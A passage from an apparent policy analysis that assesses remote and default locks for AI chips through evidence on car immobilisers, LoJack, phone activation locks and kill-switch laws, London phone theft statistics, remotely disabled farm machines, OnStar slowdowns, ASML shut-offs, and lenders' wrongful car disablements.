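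Theft of the protected cars fell by 48%, or about 119 cars a year. Insurers recorded thefts whether or not the police recovered the car, so a rise in recoveries can't explain the fall. Theft of the same models rose by 52% in states without LoJack, or about 22 extra cars a year, equal to 18% of the thefts prevented. The increase was 156% in states whose capitals were within about 320 kilometres of a LoJack state's capital. Increases further away were smaller and too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

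There is no clear evidence that thieves switched to other models, either in the LoJack states or elsewhere. Gonzalez-Navarro suggests that many of them were supplying a market for parts from particular models. But the data can't rule out such a switch. Thieves took almost 3,900 unprotected cars a year in the LoJack states, so a rise of a few dozen would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. The margin of error on the estimated change was several times larger than the 22 thefts that shifted across state lines.

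After the first year, customers had to pay about $100 a year to keep the service, and only 60% did. Theft was 51% lower for cars in their first year and still 44% lower for cars in their second. Thieves may not have known that many of the trackers were no longer in service, or they may have thought a 60% chance of a working tracker was too risky. The trackers' deterrent effect persisted despite the large gap in coverage, but the deterrent effect of locks probably would not.

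The Mexican result seems especially relevant to smuggling. A smuggler filling orders for a particular chip has little use for a different product, but may not care which country the chip comes from. If only chips sold to Southeast Asia had locks, smugglers could look for the same chips in Europe or the United States. The 18% figure shouldn't be applied to chips, though, because moving a server between continents doesn't cost the same as moving a car a few hundred kilometres.

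Ford's experience is also evidence on whether manufacturers would add locks by choice. In theory, competing firms will add them if thieves can recognise the protected goods. Ford charged the same price for cars with and without LoJack, hoping to sell more cars. Although the device almost halved theft, it apparently did little to attract buyers. Ford's market share did not increase, and in 2006 it cancelled the scheme to save money.

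### Hyundai and Kia, which left the lock out

For many years Hyundai and Kia sold cars in the United States without immobilisers. Immobilisers were standard on only 17% of their 2011 models, compared with 92% of other brands' models, according to *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024) by IIHS, a safety research body funded by insurers. For 2022 models, the figures were 84% and 96%.

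The lack of immobilisers made surprisingly little difference until many people knew about it. Until 2020, insurance claims for theft of Hyundais and Kias were close to the national average. Then videos on social media showed people how to steal them, and thefts surged. In the second half of 2023, the two brands' rate of theft claims was more than 11 times what it had been in early 2020 and more than eight times that of other brands.

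In February 2023 Hyundai and Kia began offering an anti-theft software update. A car with the update starts only when a key is in the ignition, and carries a window sticker to warn off thieves. In *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025), the Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurers' research group, compared cars with and without the update during 2023 and 2024. The comparison adjusted for model, year, state, and the driver's age and sex, among other things.

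| Type of insurance claim | Updated cars compared with cars awaiting the update |
|---|---|
| All theft, including parts and contents | 46% lower |
| Theft of the whole car | 52% lower |
| Vandalism | 50% higher |

Owners who got the update may have been more careful in other ways, so the software's effect could be smaller than it appears. But the software switches on only if the driver locks the car with the remote control, and many people use the switch on the door instead. A lock that engaged automatically would probably have prevented more thefts.

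The rise in vandalism probably came from thieves who broke a window or damaged the steering column before finding that the car would not start. The owner still had to pay for repairs.

As more owners installed the update, thieves also targeted cars without it less often. Theft claims for all eligible cars, whether or not they had received the update, fell by about 70% between the peak in mid-2023 and December 2024. The Highway Loss Data Institute suggests that thieves became aware of the fix and tried to steal these brands less often, which would be a diffusion of benefits. The craze may also have faded, and car theft was falling across the country. The institute's figures can't separate these explanations. Even after the fall, the eligible cars had 10 or 11 theft claims per 1,000 insured cars a year, compared with fewer than three for all brands.

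Uptake was also slow. By the end of 2023, after almost a year, only about 30% of the eligible cars in the insurers' database had the update, even though their owners wanted to keep them from being stolen. Someone holding smuggled AI chips would have a strong reason to refuse an update that adds a lock, so adding locks to chips already in use looks much harder than adding them to new ones.

The two brands' share of American vehicle thefts fell from 21% in 2023 to 14% by 2025, according to The Truth About Cars' *Car Thefts Dropped 23 Percent with Hyundai Elantra Most Stolen*.

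### The theft of keyless cars

Thieves have adapted to immobilisers. Many newer cars start when the key is merely nearby, and Insurance Business' *Auto theft falls 23%, but tech crimes rise* reports that American thieves increasingly target the electronics of such cars. Thefts nationwide have still fallen so far, by 16.7% in 2024 and by 23% in 2025, to just under 660,000, which F&I and Showroom's *Fewer Cars Disappeared Last Year* (2026) describes as the lowest figure in decades.

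The evidence from Australia is more mixed. In Queensland, theft claims fell by 12%, which many people attribute to the state's offer of free immobilisers. But thefts rose in Victoria, where new cars have had immobilisers since 2001. CarSafe, an Australian organisation that tracks vehicle theft, reports that thefts there rose by 41% in 2024 to 22,504, the most since 2003, and passed 33,000 in the year to September 2025. Victoria's totals include cars of every age and type, so they don't show how much of the rise came from thieves defeating newer immobilisers. They do show that theft can return on a large scale where most cars have immobilisers.

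The original immobiliser stopped most thieves for about ten years. AI chips lose much of their value as faster ones appear, so a chip lock that lasted half as long might still protect each generation while it was most worth stealing. But smugglers have far more time and money to spend on a bypass than car thieves, who had only a few minutes in the street.

### From a parked car to a stolen server

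An immobiliser locks a car by default, without a remote command, so its success is not evidence that a lock triggered remotely would work. A chip that stays off until it receives a valid key is more like an immobiliser, provided lawful users can keep the key at hand as easily as a car key.

An immobiliser also blocks the theft itself, so it can stop a joyrider who has never heard of the device. It can work even when the thief completely misjudges the expected gain, whereas a lock on a server deters only thieves who think ahead.

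Thieves can learn from failure to stop trying. Farrell notes that attempted car thefts in England and Wales also fell, but later than completed ones, as if some thieves kept trying for a while before giving up. They learned from thousands of failures, which they could discover in seconds and tell their friends about. But server thefts are much rarer, and the first person to discover the lock may be a buyer in another country.

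The biggest difference between immobilisers and remote disabling is who has the key. An immobiliser doesn't stop an owner from driving a car across a border and selling it with its keys, which is roughly what a company does when it diverts AI chips.

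## Evidence from activation locks and kill-switch laws for phones

A phone lock, like a lock on a server but unlike an engine immobiliser, does nothing to stop the theft itself. Phones have to be small and portable, so manufacturers can do little to make them harder to take. The British Home Office's *Reducing Mobile Phone Theft and Improving Security* (2014) concludes that prevention mainly means making stolen phones harder to use or sell. Many phone thieves also supply an export trade, as chip smugglers do. Phone thefts should therefore be good evidence of whether people steal less when they expect the goods to stop working, but nobody seems to have studied them as carefully as the Dutch economists studied car thefts.

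### From an option to a legal requirement

For years before 2013, smartphone owners could remotely erase a lost phone, but a thief could still reset it to its factory settings and sell it. In September 2013 Apple released Activation Lock as part of iOS 7. After a reset, an iPhone with the lock on will not work until someone enters the owner's account name and password. The feature behaves more like a default lock than a "kill switch", as newspapers called it, because it works even if nobody has noticed the theft.

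At first, owners had to turn on Activation Lock themselves. Apple made it the default with iOS 8 in September 2014, according to eWeek. Samsung told the Home Office (2013) in October 2013 that its new devices had a similar feature called Reactivation Lock, and Google later built one into Android, the system that most other phones use.

In June 2013 New York's attorney general Eric Schneiderman, San Francisco's district attorney George Gascón and others formed the Secure Our Smartphones Initiative to press phone makers to act. Gascón and Schneiderman later chaired it with London's mayor, Boris Johnson. In February 2014 Gascón and a state senator proposed a kill-switch law for California. That April, Apple and other manufacturers agreed that every phone they sold from July 2015 would let its owner erase it and prevent its reactivation, as MacRumors' *iOS 7's Activation Lock Feature Helping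 Reduce iPhone Theft* (2014) reports.

Minnesota passed the first state kill-switch law in May 2014, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Kill switch' tech cut iPhone thefts by 40 percent in San Francisco*, and California passed its own later that year. Both set a deadline of July 1, 2015. According to FindLaw, Minnesota required phones to have a lock but not to have it turned on, while California required it to be on from the start.

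Apple introduced its lock before either law, which fits the prediction that manufacturers add locks voluntarily when their customers are the victims of theft. But the incentive may be weak. *Preventing phone theft and robbery* (Farrell, 2015) points out that a victim usually buys another phone, so the manufacturer gains a sale, and that mobile networks can earn money from calls on both the old phone and the new one. It cites a 2013 report that American networks had rejected a kill switch and that officials accused them of protecting their income from phone insurance. The networks acted much faster against criminals who copied phones' identities to make free calls, because that fraud cost the industry millions. The GSMA, the networks' trade body, still insisted in *Tackling device theft* (2025) that the industry had not created the problem of phone theft.

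### What the cities reported

San Francisco, New York and London soon announced large falls in phone theft. MacRumors and iClarified's *iOS 7's Activation Lock Feature Has Helped Reduce iPhone Theft* reported figures for the first months. In February 2015 the campaign's three leaders released figures for a longer period, which appear in MacSurfer, Fortune's *Those ‘kill switches’ on smartphones are working* (2015) and SC Media's *Smartphone thefts decline following introduction of “kill switch”*. The figures are easy to confuse because they cover different crimes and periods.

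| City | Type of crime | Period | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | iPhone theft | First months after iOS 7 | −38% | MacRumors |
| London | iPhone theft | First months after iOS 7 | −24% | MacRumors |
| New York | Robbery of Apple products | January to May 2014, compared with a year earlier | −19% | iClarified |
| New York | Grand larceny of Apple products | January to May 2014, compared with a year earlier | −29% | iClarified |
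| San Francisco | iPhone theft | 12 months after iOS 7 | −40% | Fortune |
| New York | iPhone theft | 12 months after iOS 7 | −25% | Fortune |
| San Francisco | Robbery of any phone | January 2013 to December 2014 | −27% | SC Media |
| New York | Robbery of any phone | January 2013 to December 2014 | −16% | SC Media |
| London | Smartphone theft | October 2013 to October 2014 | −40% | MacSurfer |
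| London | Phone theft, monthly average | Since September 2013 | −50% | MacSurfer |

In both American cities, iPhone theft fell more than phone robbery in general, as one would expect if Apple's lock was responsible. The comparison is rough, though, because robbery involves force or threats and most phone theft does not.

The three cities were also the ones whose officials had campaigned for the lock. Commsrisk's *Smartphone ‘Kill Switch’ Is No Cure for Crime* summarises the Wall Street Journal's findings from other cities, where the pattern was less consistent. Phone crime fell by only 11% in Oakland and 17% in Austin, and rose by 32% in Seattle. Oakland is just across the bay from San Francisco, so thieves in the two cities presumably knew much the same about the lock and could sell to the same buyers. Apple supplied the same software to every city, so local factors must explain much of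 the variation.

The reported halving of phone thefts in London looks exaggerated. Londoners reported almost 100,000 phones stolen in 2013, so halving that number would have meant about 50,000 fewer victims a year, but the officials put the reduction at 20,000. They may have counted only some types of theft or started from an unusually bad month. Apple launched two new iPhones at the same time as iOS 7, and the Home Office paper notes that thefts rose at that point, as they do after most launches. A comparison that starts in September or October 2013 therefore starts near a peak, and thefts would probably have fallen afterwards even without a lock.

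It is also a little surprising that an optional lock had such a large effect so quickly. A thief could not tell which iPhones had it on, and in the invented phone example used earlier, about 93% of phones would need the lock before a typical theft became unprofitable. The gradual model of theft fits the early figures better. If half of iPhones had that lock on, the expected value of a stolen one and the number of thefts would both fall by about a third (0.5 × 0.675), which is close to what San Francisco and New York reported. So the early figures are plausible if plenty of owners turned the lock on and thieves vary a good deal in what they will risk for a phone.

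### A closer look at London's police records

The Home Office paper gives the most detailed analysis of the lock's early effect, drawing on work by the Behavioural Insights Team, a company that began as a British government unit and applies psychology to public policy. The team examined Metropolitan Police records of phone thefts in London from August 2012 to early January 2014. iPhones made up more than half of the stolen phones, but they were also very common, so this alone did not prove that thieves preferred them.

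To separate preference from popularity, the team used an idea that Farrell and a colleague had published in 2007. Someone who snatches a phone from a person's hand can see what it is, but someone who steals a handbag usually doesn't know which phone is inside. Phones lost in bags and burglaries therefore give a rough sample of all the phones in use. The Mobile Phone Theft Ratio for a model is

*ratio* = *share of targeted thefts* / *share of untargeted thefts*.

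Suppose a model accounts for 22% of snatched phones but 10% of phones that thieves took without seeing them. The ratio of the two shares is 2.2, so thieves take that model 120% more often than they would by chance. The Home Office subtracts 1 from the ratio before publishing it, so an average phone scores zero and this one scores 1.2.

The four most targeted models were all iPhones, including the 5S and 5C, which Apple launched with iOS 7. So thieves were still seeking out phones that had Activation Lock available from the day they went on sale. But new iPhones are especially desirable, and many of their owners may have left the lock off.

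The team also tracked daily iPhone thefts. By the end of the period, there were 3 to 15 fewer a day than the previous trend predicted, a statistically significant difference. The paper doesn't include a percentage, but a reader who commented on the team's article about the research estimated daily totals from its chart. By those estimates, iPhone thefts fell from about 155 a day to 120 in the 100 days after iOS 7. The fall beyond the trend would then be between 2% and 11%, much less than the cities' headline figures. Most of the remaining drop may have been the launch surge fading.

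*Stop Thief! How data can help prevent mobile phone theft* (Ruda, Bradon and Halpern, 2014) states that thefts of Apple phones fell from about 2 times the number of Samsung thefts to about 1.5 times. A reader objected that the chart used different scales for the two brands, which made their totals look closer than they were. With Samsung thefts steady at 40 to 50 a day, Apple thefts would have fallen from about 3.4 times the Samsung number to 2.7 times. Under both versions, Apple thefts fell by around a quarter relative to Samsung thefts, so the mistake, if there was one, affects the trend less than it first seems.

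Samsung is an imperfect comparison because some of its phones had their own lock by then. If that lock also deterred thieves, the comparison would understate the effect of Apple's lock. It would overstate the effect if iPhone thieves had switched to Samsungs, but the Samsung total held steady, so there is no sign of a large switch.

iOS 7 changed more than the activation lock. Ruda and colleagues mention that it also encouraged people to protect their phones with a passcode, which they now had to opt out of. Meanwhile the police were running Operation Ringtone, which they had launched in February 2013. They sent extra patrols to places where thefts were common and worked with second-hand dealers to identify stolen phones. The operation would have affected all brands, so it is unlikely to explain why iPhone thefts fell relative to Samsung thefts, but it could explain some of the fall across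 London.

Three months was also a short time for thieves to learn about the lock. *Reducing mobile phone theft and improving security*, a second Home Office paper published in March 2016, covers 2015, when the lock was already on by default. According to the Behavioural Insights Team, reported phone theft in London had fallen by about another 20% since 2014. The most targeted phone was now the HTC M8, and Apple and Samsung models took the next seven places.

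The change in ranking doesn't establish displacement, in which thieves give up iPhones for other makes, because the ratio measures each model against the average. If thieves lose interest in iPhones, the scores of other phones rise even if thefts of those phones don't. Since total thefts were falling, the change probably came more from fewer iPhone thefts than from more thefts of HTC phones. Apple and Samsung still accounted for 81% of stolen phones.

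### Did the laws make any difference?

Supporters of the kill-switch laws often cite a fall in phone theft across the United States. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, estimated that 3.1 million Americans had a smartphone stolen in 2013 and 2.1 million in 2014. But California's requirement took effect only in July 2015, so the fall could reflect Apple's lock or anticipation of a law, but not compliance with a requirement already in force. The estimate for 2012, when iPhones had no activation lock, was 1.6 million. The 2013 figure was nearly double that, and the 2014 figure was still about 30% higher than in 2012.

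ABC7 News' *Smartphone theft down in San Francisco thanks to recent state law* (2017) gives figures from after the deadline. Smartphone robberies in San Francisco fell by 22% between 2015 and 2016, and by 50% between 2013 and 2016. Officials credited the law. A report on MacSurfer notes that the city's larcenies, meaning thefts without force, fell by 8% between 2015 and 2016, and that overall property crime fell by 9%. Phone robberies ended up about 15% lower than if they had fallen at the same rate as larcenies (0.78 / 0.92 = 0.85), so general trends account for part of the decline but not most of it.

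Other kinds of crime were also falling in the first year of the lock. The Mayor of London's *London and New York reaffirm their global crime fighting partnership* (2015) announced both a "major turnaround in smartphone theft" and the two cities' lowest homicide figures since the 1960s. A phone lock might prevent the occasional fatal robbery, but it could hardly explain homicides falling that low.

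Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of the laws, and one would be difficult to do. The comparison that worked for Dutch cars can't be used here, because Apple delivered its lock as a software update and older iPhones got it at the same time as new ones. There is also no obvious group of states to compare with California, because the manufacturers had promised locks on all their new phones from the month the law took effect and had little reason to make less secure phones for other states.

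A researcher could probably isolate at most the effect of making the lock a default, since California required this and the manufacturers' agreement apparently did not. Apple had already made that change nine months before the deadline, so the law's main contribution for iPhones may have been the threat of it. Farrell describes a similar history in the car industry, where manufacturers often improved security only when regulation or publicity about theft rates pushed them to.

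A chip maker could help researchers measure whether a lock deters theft by introducing it on some chip models before others and recording which servers had it. Otherwise, a lock on AI chips could have a large effect on theft, and people could still disagree about whether it worked.

### Where stolen phones go

The oldest remote measure against phone theft is the blacklist. Every phone has a 15-digit serial number, the IMEI, which it sends to the mobile network when it is switched on. When an owner reports a theft, the network can refuse service to the phone with that number. British networks block a phone within 24 hours of a report and share the number with one another within 48, according to the Home Office. In principle, blacklisting removes most of a stolen phone's value without changing the phone itself.

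Blacklisting's weakness is that every other network has to cooperate. An international database has combined countries' blacklists since 1996, but in 2012 only eight countries had connected all their networks to it, and another 16 had connected some. Canada and the United States adopted blacklisting in 2013. Farrell reports that the main destinations for stolen phones did little or no blacklisting, so a phone blocked in London could still make calls in those places. British newspapers reported in 2013 that phones stolen in the UK could sell for up to £1,000 abroad.

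Activation Lock does not have this weakness, because the phone needs approval from Apple's servers wherever it is. A register of smuggled AI chips would affect only data centres that chose to check it, and a Chinese buyer would have no reason to. A lock in the chip could work without the buyer's cooperation, provided the chip could not run without outside permission.

Criminals can also change a stolen phone's serial number. Britain made this illegal in 2002, yet Farrell cites a study estimating that 5% to 8% of phones in use there had altered numbers. Networks can detect many of these phones because an altered number usually matches another phone's, and Vodafone Ireland blocked such duplicates. Farrell thinks routine checks like this could greatly reduce the number of stolen phones in use, but few networks seem to have done them.

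Thieves can also sell stolen phones to businesses that look legitimate. In 2014 a Canadian company was offering to buy 256 models of phone and tablet by post, paying more than $200 for many smartphones. It asked sellers to declare that they owned the device but had no apparent means of checking. In Britain, 15 firms that claimed to represent 90% of the trade agreed in 2010 to check phones against a register of stolen ones. Farrell doubts that such a promise meant much without enforcement, since an employee offered an expensive phone could ignore the register.

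The Canadian company required sellers of Apple products to turn off "Find My iPhone" and remove their accounts. Farrell objects that this made stolen phones harder to identify. The requirement also meant that the company would not pay for a phone with Activation Lock on. Even a buyer who asked no questions about ownership had a commercial reason to check for the lock, and a thief who couldn't remove it had to sell elsewhere.

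It is uncertain how much of the trade in stolen phones is international. One widely repeated estimate, which seems to come from old research by the network O2, is that stolen phones made up 90% of sales in Russia. Farrell treats the figure as dated and, as a caution, cites research finding that criminals smuggled far fewer British cars than commentators had supposed. He also mentions a survey in which Motorola was the most popular make in Russia, although the company didn't sell phones there. He takes this as a sign of stolen imports, but traders could have bought many of those phones lawfully elsewhere. The same problem arises with Nvidia chips in China, because finding a product where its maker doesn't sell it doesn't show how it got there.

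### What a locked phone is worth

Nobody seems to have measured how much of its value a phone keeps once it is locked. The Home Office paper mentions police intelligence that black-market prices for some iPhones fell after iOS 7, but gives no amounts. The best measure would compare what the same dealer pays for locked and unlocked phones of the same model. Police who raid phone shops could probably collect such prices.

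The share is clearly above zero. A locked phone still has a screen, a battery and cameras, and London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, describes street traders who unlock stolen phones or break them up for parts. The personal data may also be worth something. In a 2011 survey, people valued the data on their phones at £760 on average, though a thief would presumably get much less for it. A thief who takes a phone while its owner is using it can get into the data, and perhaps the bank accounts, even if the phone is locked later.

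In the Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026), Khan puts London's trade in stolen phones at £50 million a year. That is about £600 for each of the 81,439 phone thefts and robberies in 2024. The figure may represent what the phones were worth before the thefts, since £600 is closer to the price of a good working phone than to the price of its parts. If it is instead what thieves and dealers make, locks have done little to reduce the value of stolen phones.

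### The return of phone theft in London

Activation locks do not seem to have permanently removed the profit from phone theft, which was still common in London in 2024, ten years after iPhones began to come with the lock on by default. The Metropolitan Police recorded 3,311 phone thefts and robberies in August 2022 and an average of almost 6,800 a month in 2024. The 2024 total was not far below the almost 100,000 phones that Londoners reported stolen in 2013, although the two counts may not include quite the same crimes.

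Many of the new thieves rode electric bikes and snatched phones while people were using them. The stolen phones entered an organised trade that ran from street thieves through handlers to exporters. The phones rise in value when they reach countries such as China, according to GMX. The Home Office's *Crackdown to halt rise in phone thefts* describes how the government called manufacturers to a summit and asked a national police intelligence unit to find out who was stealing the phones and where they ended up. One official said at the summit that "we can't arrest our way out of mobile phone crime", the Home Office reports.

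In March 2026 Sir Mark Rowley, the head of the Metropolitan Police, told phone companies that he would ask the government to legislate unless they stopped people reusing stolen phones, according to Vibe 107.6's *Police push tech firms to make stolen phones unusable for thieves*. Rogerson's (2026) *Hate phone snatching?* reports that by June Apple had stopped criminals from using illicit software to reset stolen iPhones. Apple had also turned on Stolen Device Protection by default. When an iPhone is in an unfamiliar place, this feature delays changes to its passwords and other security settings, so that someone who snatches an unlocked phone can't immediately take over the owner's account.

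Apple also began to share data with the police on whether stolen phones reappear on a network. IBTimes UK's *Apple Kill Switch Makes Stolen iPhones Unsellable Worldwide* (2026) reports that reactivations fell by around 60%. The block on illicit resets is a more likely cause than the data-sharing deal, which the article credits, because sharing data doesn't lock a phone. The true fall might be smaller if the police sample contained recently stolen phones that had not yet reached a buyer abroad.

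A fall of 60% could matter a great deal to thieves. Suppose half of stolen iPhones used to come back into use and now only 20% do, so the lock holds 80% of the time instead of 50%. With the other numbers from the earlier phone example, the thief's average gain would drop from $100 to $10. Some thieves would stop and others would carry on for a while. Rowley describes the same mechanism when he says that if nobody can reactivate stolen phones, "their value collapses, and so does the incentive to steal them".

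The latest police figures show a substantial fall in theft. The table's total for late 2025 is the full-year total minus the total for the first eight months.

| Period | Phone thefts and robberies in London | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 81,439 | 6,787 |
| January to August 2025 | 49,136 | 6,142 |
| September to December 2025 | 22,731 | 5,683 |
| January to August 2026 | 39,793 | 4,974 |
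| August 2026 alone | 3,963 | 3,963 |

Phone theft was already falling in 2025, before Apple introduced the new protections, so they can't have started the decline, though they may have accelerated it. Thefts in August 2026 were well below the year's average, but part of that is probably seasonal, since the Behavioural Insights Team found in the 2015 data that phone theft drops in summer.

The police give most of the credit to their own work. They arrested more than 700 people in September 2026 alone and visited 220 second-hand phone shops. They use drones and fast electric bikes, and a policy change lets officers knock thieves off their bikes with police cars, 9to5Mac reports. CBS News' *London police use tech to tackle masked phone snatchers* also attributes the fall to a dedicated task force.

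The geography of the decline gives some support to the police's view. Phone theft fell by almost 50% in Westminster, the centre of London's tourist trade, compared with about 20% across the city. Concentrated policing can explain this gap more easily than Apple's changes, which apply to every iPhone in the world. Thieves in Westminster might be unusually dependent on reselling iPhones, but that would have to account for a large difference.

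IBTimes UK says thieves might turn to Android phones, and the Metropolitan Police wants the government to consider a law requiring the whole industry to meet Apple's commitments. The published theft totals do not separate phones by make, so they can't show whether thieves have begun to switch. A large switch would have slowed the overall decline in thefts, but the decline has not slowed so far.

### Whether the lock failed or the trade adapted

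The illicit reset software clearly defeated the lock. Farrell had worried about this in 2015. American legislators wanted owners to be able to reactivate recovered phones, so the lock had to be reversible, and he suspected criminals would learn to reverse it too. Apple eventually closed the gap, but the Metropolitan Police says this followed more than two years of talks with the company.

Locked phones were still sold for parts because the lock stopped people from using the whole phone but left most of its components usable. This may be less of a problem for AI chips, because the processor accounts for much of a server's value and is the part a lock would disable.

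Thieves have since begun to target the owner. The Metropolitan Police say early data suggest that, as phones have become harder to unlock, more criminals are contacting their victims and posing as a trusted organisation to get the passwords. Some use threats. Neither method requires a flaw in the lock. Anyone who could unlock a stolen server would be exposed to similar tricks and threats, with far more money at stake.

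The phone evidence supports a weaker claim than the campaigners made in 2015. Activation locks probably reduced theft for some years, though nobody has measured well by how much. Theft returned once there was a trade in unlocking the phones, dismantling them or selling them abroad. Engine immobilisers have had a more lasting effect on car theft, perhaps because a phone thief can hand the phone to a specialist who has weeks to work on it, as someone who steals a server also can.

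Apple was able to strengthen its lock after twelve years because it still controlled the software on phones it had already sold, and most owners wanted the protection. Smugglers would refuse such an update, so the lock built into their chips at the factory would have to hold for as long as the chips were worth smuggling.

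## Remote shut-offs that worked, misfired or were abused

Most of the evidence from cars and phones concerns default locks. Researchers have hardly studied on-command locks, so most evidence about them comes from news stories and court papers, which show what can happen but not how often. Reporters are also more likely to cover a shut-off that works, like the disabling of a tractor in Chechnya that made headlines around the world, than a shut-off order that never arrives.

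### Farm machines taken from a Ukrainian dealer

In spring 2022, Russian troops emptied a John Deere farm machinery dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Fylyppov and Lister report in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* that the equipment was taken more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves couldn't use it because someone had locked it remotely. The trade magazine Farm Equipment lists two combine harvesters, a tractor and a planter among the stolen machines, and indicates that only some of the machines reached Chechnya. According to DW, the troops took 27 machines worth almost $5 million, or about $185,000 each on average, and the combines cost $300,000 each. Those prices are close to the $250,000 assumed earlier for an AI server, so the machines are a better match for AI hardware than phones are.

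Each step that an on-command lock needs seems to have worked. The dealer knew about the theft at once and could track the machines by satellite to a village called Zakhan Yurt. The machines could also receive the order to lock, unlike a switched-off server in a truck.

Even so, the dealer does not appear to have recovered anything. World Agritech's *Russian ag equipment theft in Ukraine thwarted* (2022) describes the equipment as languishing at a farm near Grozny that May. The dealer's contact believed the thieves had found consultants in Russia to try to bypass the lock, and said they would make some money from spare parts even if that failed. If the parts were worth a fifth of the price, as in the earlier server example, the 27 machines would still bring in about $1 million. That would make the theft well worthwhile for soldiers who paid nothing for the machines and had little reason to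 fear arrest.

The thieves can't have known about the lock, since nobody would haul a combine harvester 700 miles knowing that it would not start, so the lock can't have deterred them. The publicity might have deterred later thieves, but nobody seems to have compared the number of farm-machine thefts before and after. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because wartime thefts depend on which towns the army holds.

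The story also comes largely from one unnamed businessman. The Drive's *John Deere tractors stolen by Russia in Ukraine remotely disabled* (2022) notes that the reports it drew on did not identify who disabled the machines, while Farm Equipment credits the dealership. This matters because a dealer that locks its own stock is protecting its property, while a manufacturer that can do the same has power over every machine it has sold.

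### Stolen cars that the maker slowed down

General Motors has a longer record with remote shut-offs. Its OnStar subscription service can locate stolen cars, and from the 2009 models onwards it could also slow many of them down. PursuitResponse describes the procedure. An OnStar adviser first flashes the car's lights so the police can confirm they are behind the right one. Once the officers signal that it is safe, the adviser sends a command that cuts engine power but leaves the steering and brakes working.

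OnStar first slowed a stolen vehicle during a chase in October 2009, after a gunman in California took a Chevrolet Tahoe. The owner, who knew about OnStar, persuaded his passenger to hand everything over. When the truck slowed, the driver ran but was soon in custody, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OnStar stops truck that was carjacked at gunpoint* (2009). Police recovered the truck less than 16 minutes after someone contacted OnStar, Automotive Fleet reports. In a later case in Beloit, Wisconsin, OnStar slowed a stolen Buick within eight minutes of officers learning its location, and they caught both suspects. In both cases, the thieves were left with no vehicle or parts to sell.

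Such successes were rare, though. *OnStar celebrates five years of stolen vehicle slowdowns* (2013) reports five to seven slowdowns a month, or 60 to 84 a year. GM had planned to offer the feature on nearly 1.7 million vehicles from the 2009 model year alone, so OnStar slowed fewer than one equipped car in 20,000 each year. Over 17 years it had also located more than 59,000 stolen vehicles, an average of about 3,500 a year, or roughly 50 for every one it slowed.

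Nobody appears to have measured whether thefts of GM cars fell because of the slowdowns, which were rare enough that a car thief could work for decades without experiencing one. If OnStar deterred anyone, it probably did so mainly through tracking, as LoJack did.

OnStar's safeguard would also be hard to copy for AI chips. It depends on a police officer seeing the car before anyone slows it down, but someone deciding whether to disable a server in a foreign data centre would usually have to rely on records and signals alone.

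### A shut-off that nobody has used

Bloomberg's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* reports, from unnamed sources, that the Dutch company ASML and its Taiwanese customer TSMC have ways to disable ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines if China invades Taiwan. ASML is the only maker of these machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips and cost more than €200 million each. When the Dutch government asked about the threat, ASML reassured officials that it could disable the machines remotely, according to the Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*.

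Data Center Dynamics' *ASML adds remote kill switch to TSMC's EUV machines* notes that neither company has disclosed how the shut-off would work. There is also no public record of anyone using it on a seized machine. It is therefore evidence that a manufacturer and at least one government consider such a lock worth having, but not that the lock would work. Its deterrent effect would be almost impossible to observe, since a government deciding whether to invade a country would consider much more than the machines.

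ASML may not need the remote shut-off. Evertiq's *ASML* argues that the machines need many technicians, who would probably leave during an invasion, and that production would stop without them. Equipment that depends on constant service from its maker already has something like an expiring licence. AI chips have much less of this protection, because a competent data-centre operator can keep them running without the manufacturer's staff.

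### Borrowers who could not start their cars

The best records of mistakes with remote shut-offs come from American car loans. Some lenders fit cars with a starter-interruption device, which can sound warning beeps or stop the car from starting if the borrower misses a payment. This is an on-command lock, with the lender rather than the borrower as the key holder.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, sued the loan company USASF Servicing over its use of devices that remotely disable cars. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. USASF Servicing, LLC* (2023) describes the company's policy. After a missed payment, the car would beep for ten seconds every time the driver turned it on or off. On the fifth day, the company would disable the car unless the borrower had promised to pay.

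USASF admitted wrongly disabling cars at least 7,500 times since 2016. In at least 5,200 of those cases, the borrower was not in default or had promised to pay. In another 1,500, the company had explicitly promised not to disable the car. It also sent more than 71,000 false warnings. It blamed programming errors, communication failures between systems and human error.

USASF went bankrupt and never answered the lawsuit, so the CFPB won *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. USASF Servicing, LLC* (US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, 2024) by default. The judge still refused to accept the CFPB's estimates of harm until an expert had supported them. The court then accepted $500 as a conservative estimate of the harm to a typical borrower from one wrongful disabling, and $100 for each day of false warnings.

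| Error | Damages |
|---|---|
| Cars wrongly disabled | $3,760,266 |
| False warnings | $21,250,300 |
| Cars wrongly repossessed | $508,800 |

The false warnings did more than five times as much total damage as the disabled cars, because there were so many and they often lasted for days. A chip lock that warned customers before acting would prevent some wrongful shut-offs, but the warnings would do harm too, because an engineer who learns that a data centre will stop in four days has to drop other work and find out why.

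Lenders other than USASF also misused these devices. CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights, Issue 28, Fall 2022* (2022) describes unfair or deceptive practices that examiners found involving devices that interfered with driving. According to Compliance Alliance's *CFPB Publishes Fall Supervisory Highlights*, loan companies had activated them when borrowers were not behind on their payments. Examiners look for violations, so these findings can't show how common the problem is among all lenders.

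USASF's devices apparently followed the instructions from the company's systems, but the instructions were wrong. A chip lock would also depend on accurate records, and there is reason to doubt the records on AI chips. If a key holder had disabled every Megaspeed chip that Nvidia could not at first find, it might have shut down tens of thousands that were later found.

### Donated phones that recyclers had to scrap

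Activation locks misfire when people give away old phones without removing their accounts. The next owner then cannot use the phone. The Wireless Alliance, a recycling company in Colorado, received more than 66,000 activation-locked but otherwise reusable iPhones between 2015 and 2019, according to *Locked Out*, a report by the consumer group CoPIRG Foundation. In 2018, one in four iPhones the company received was locked.

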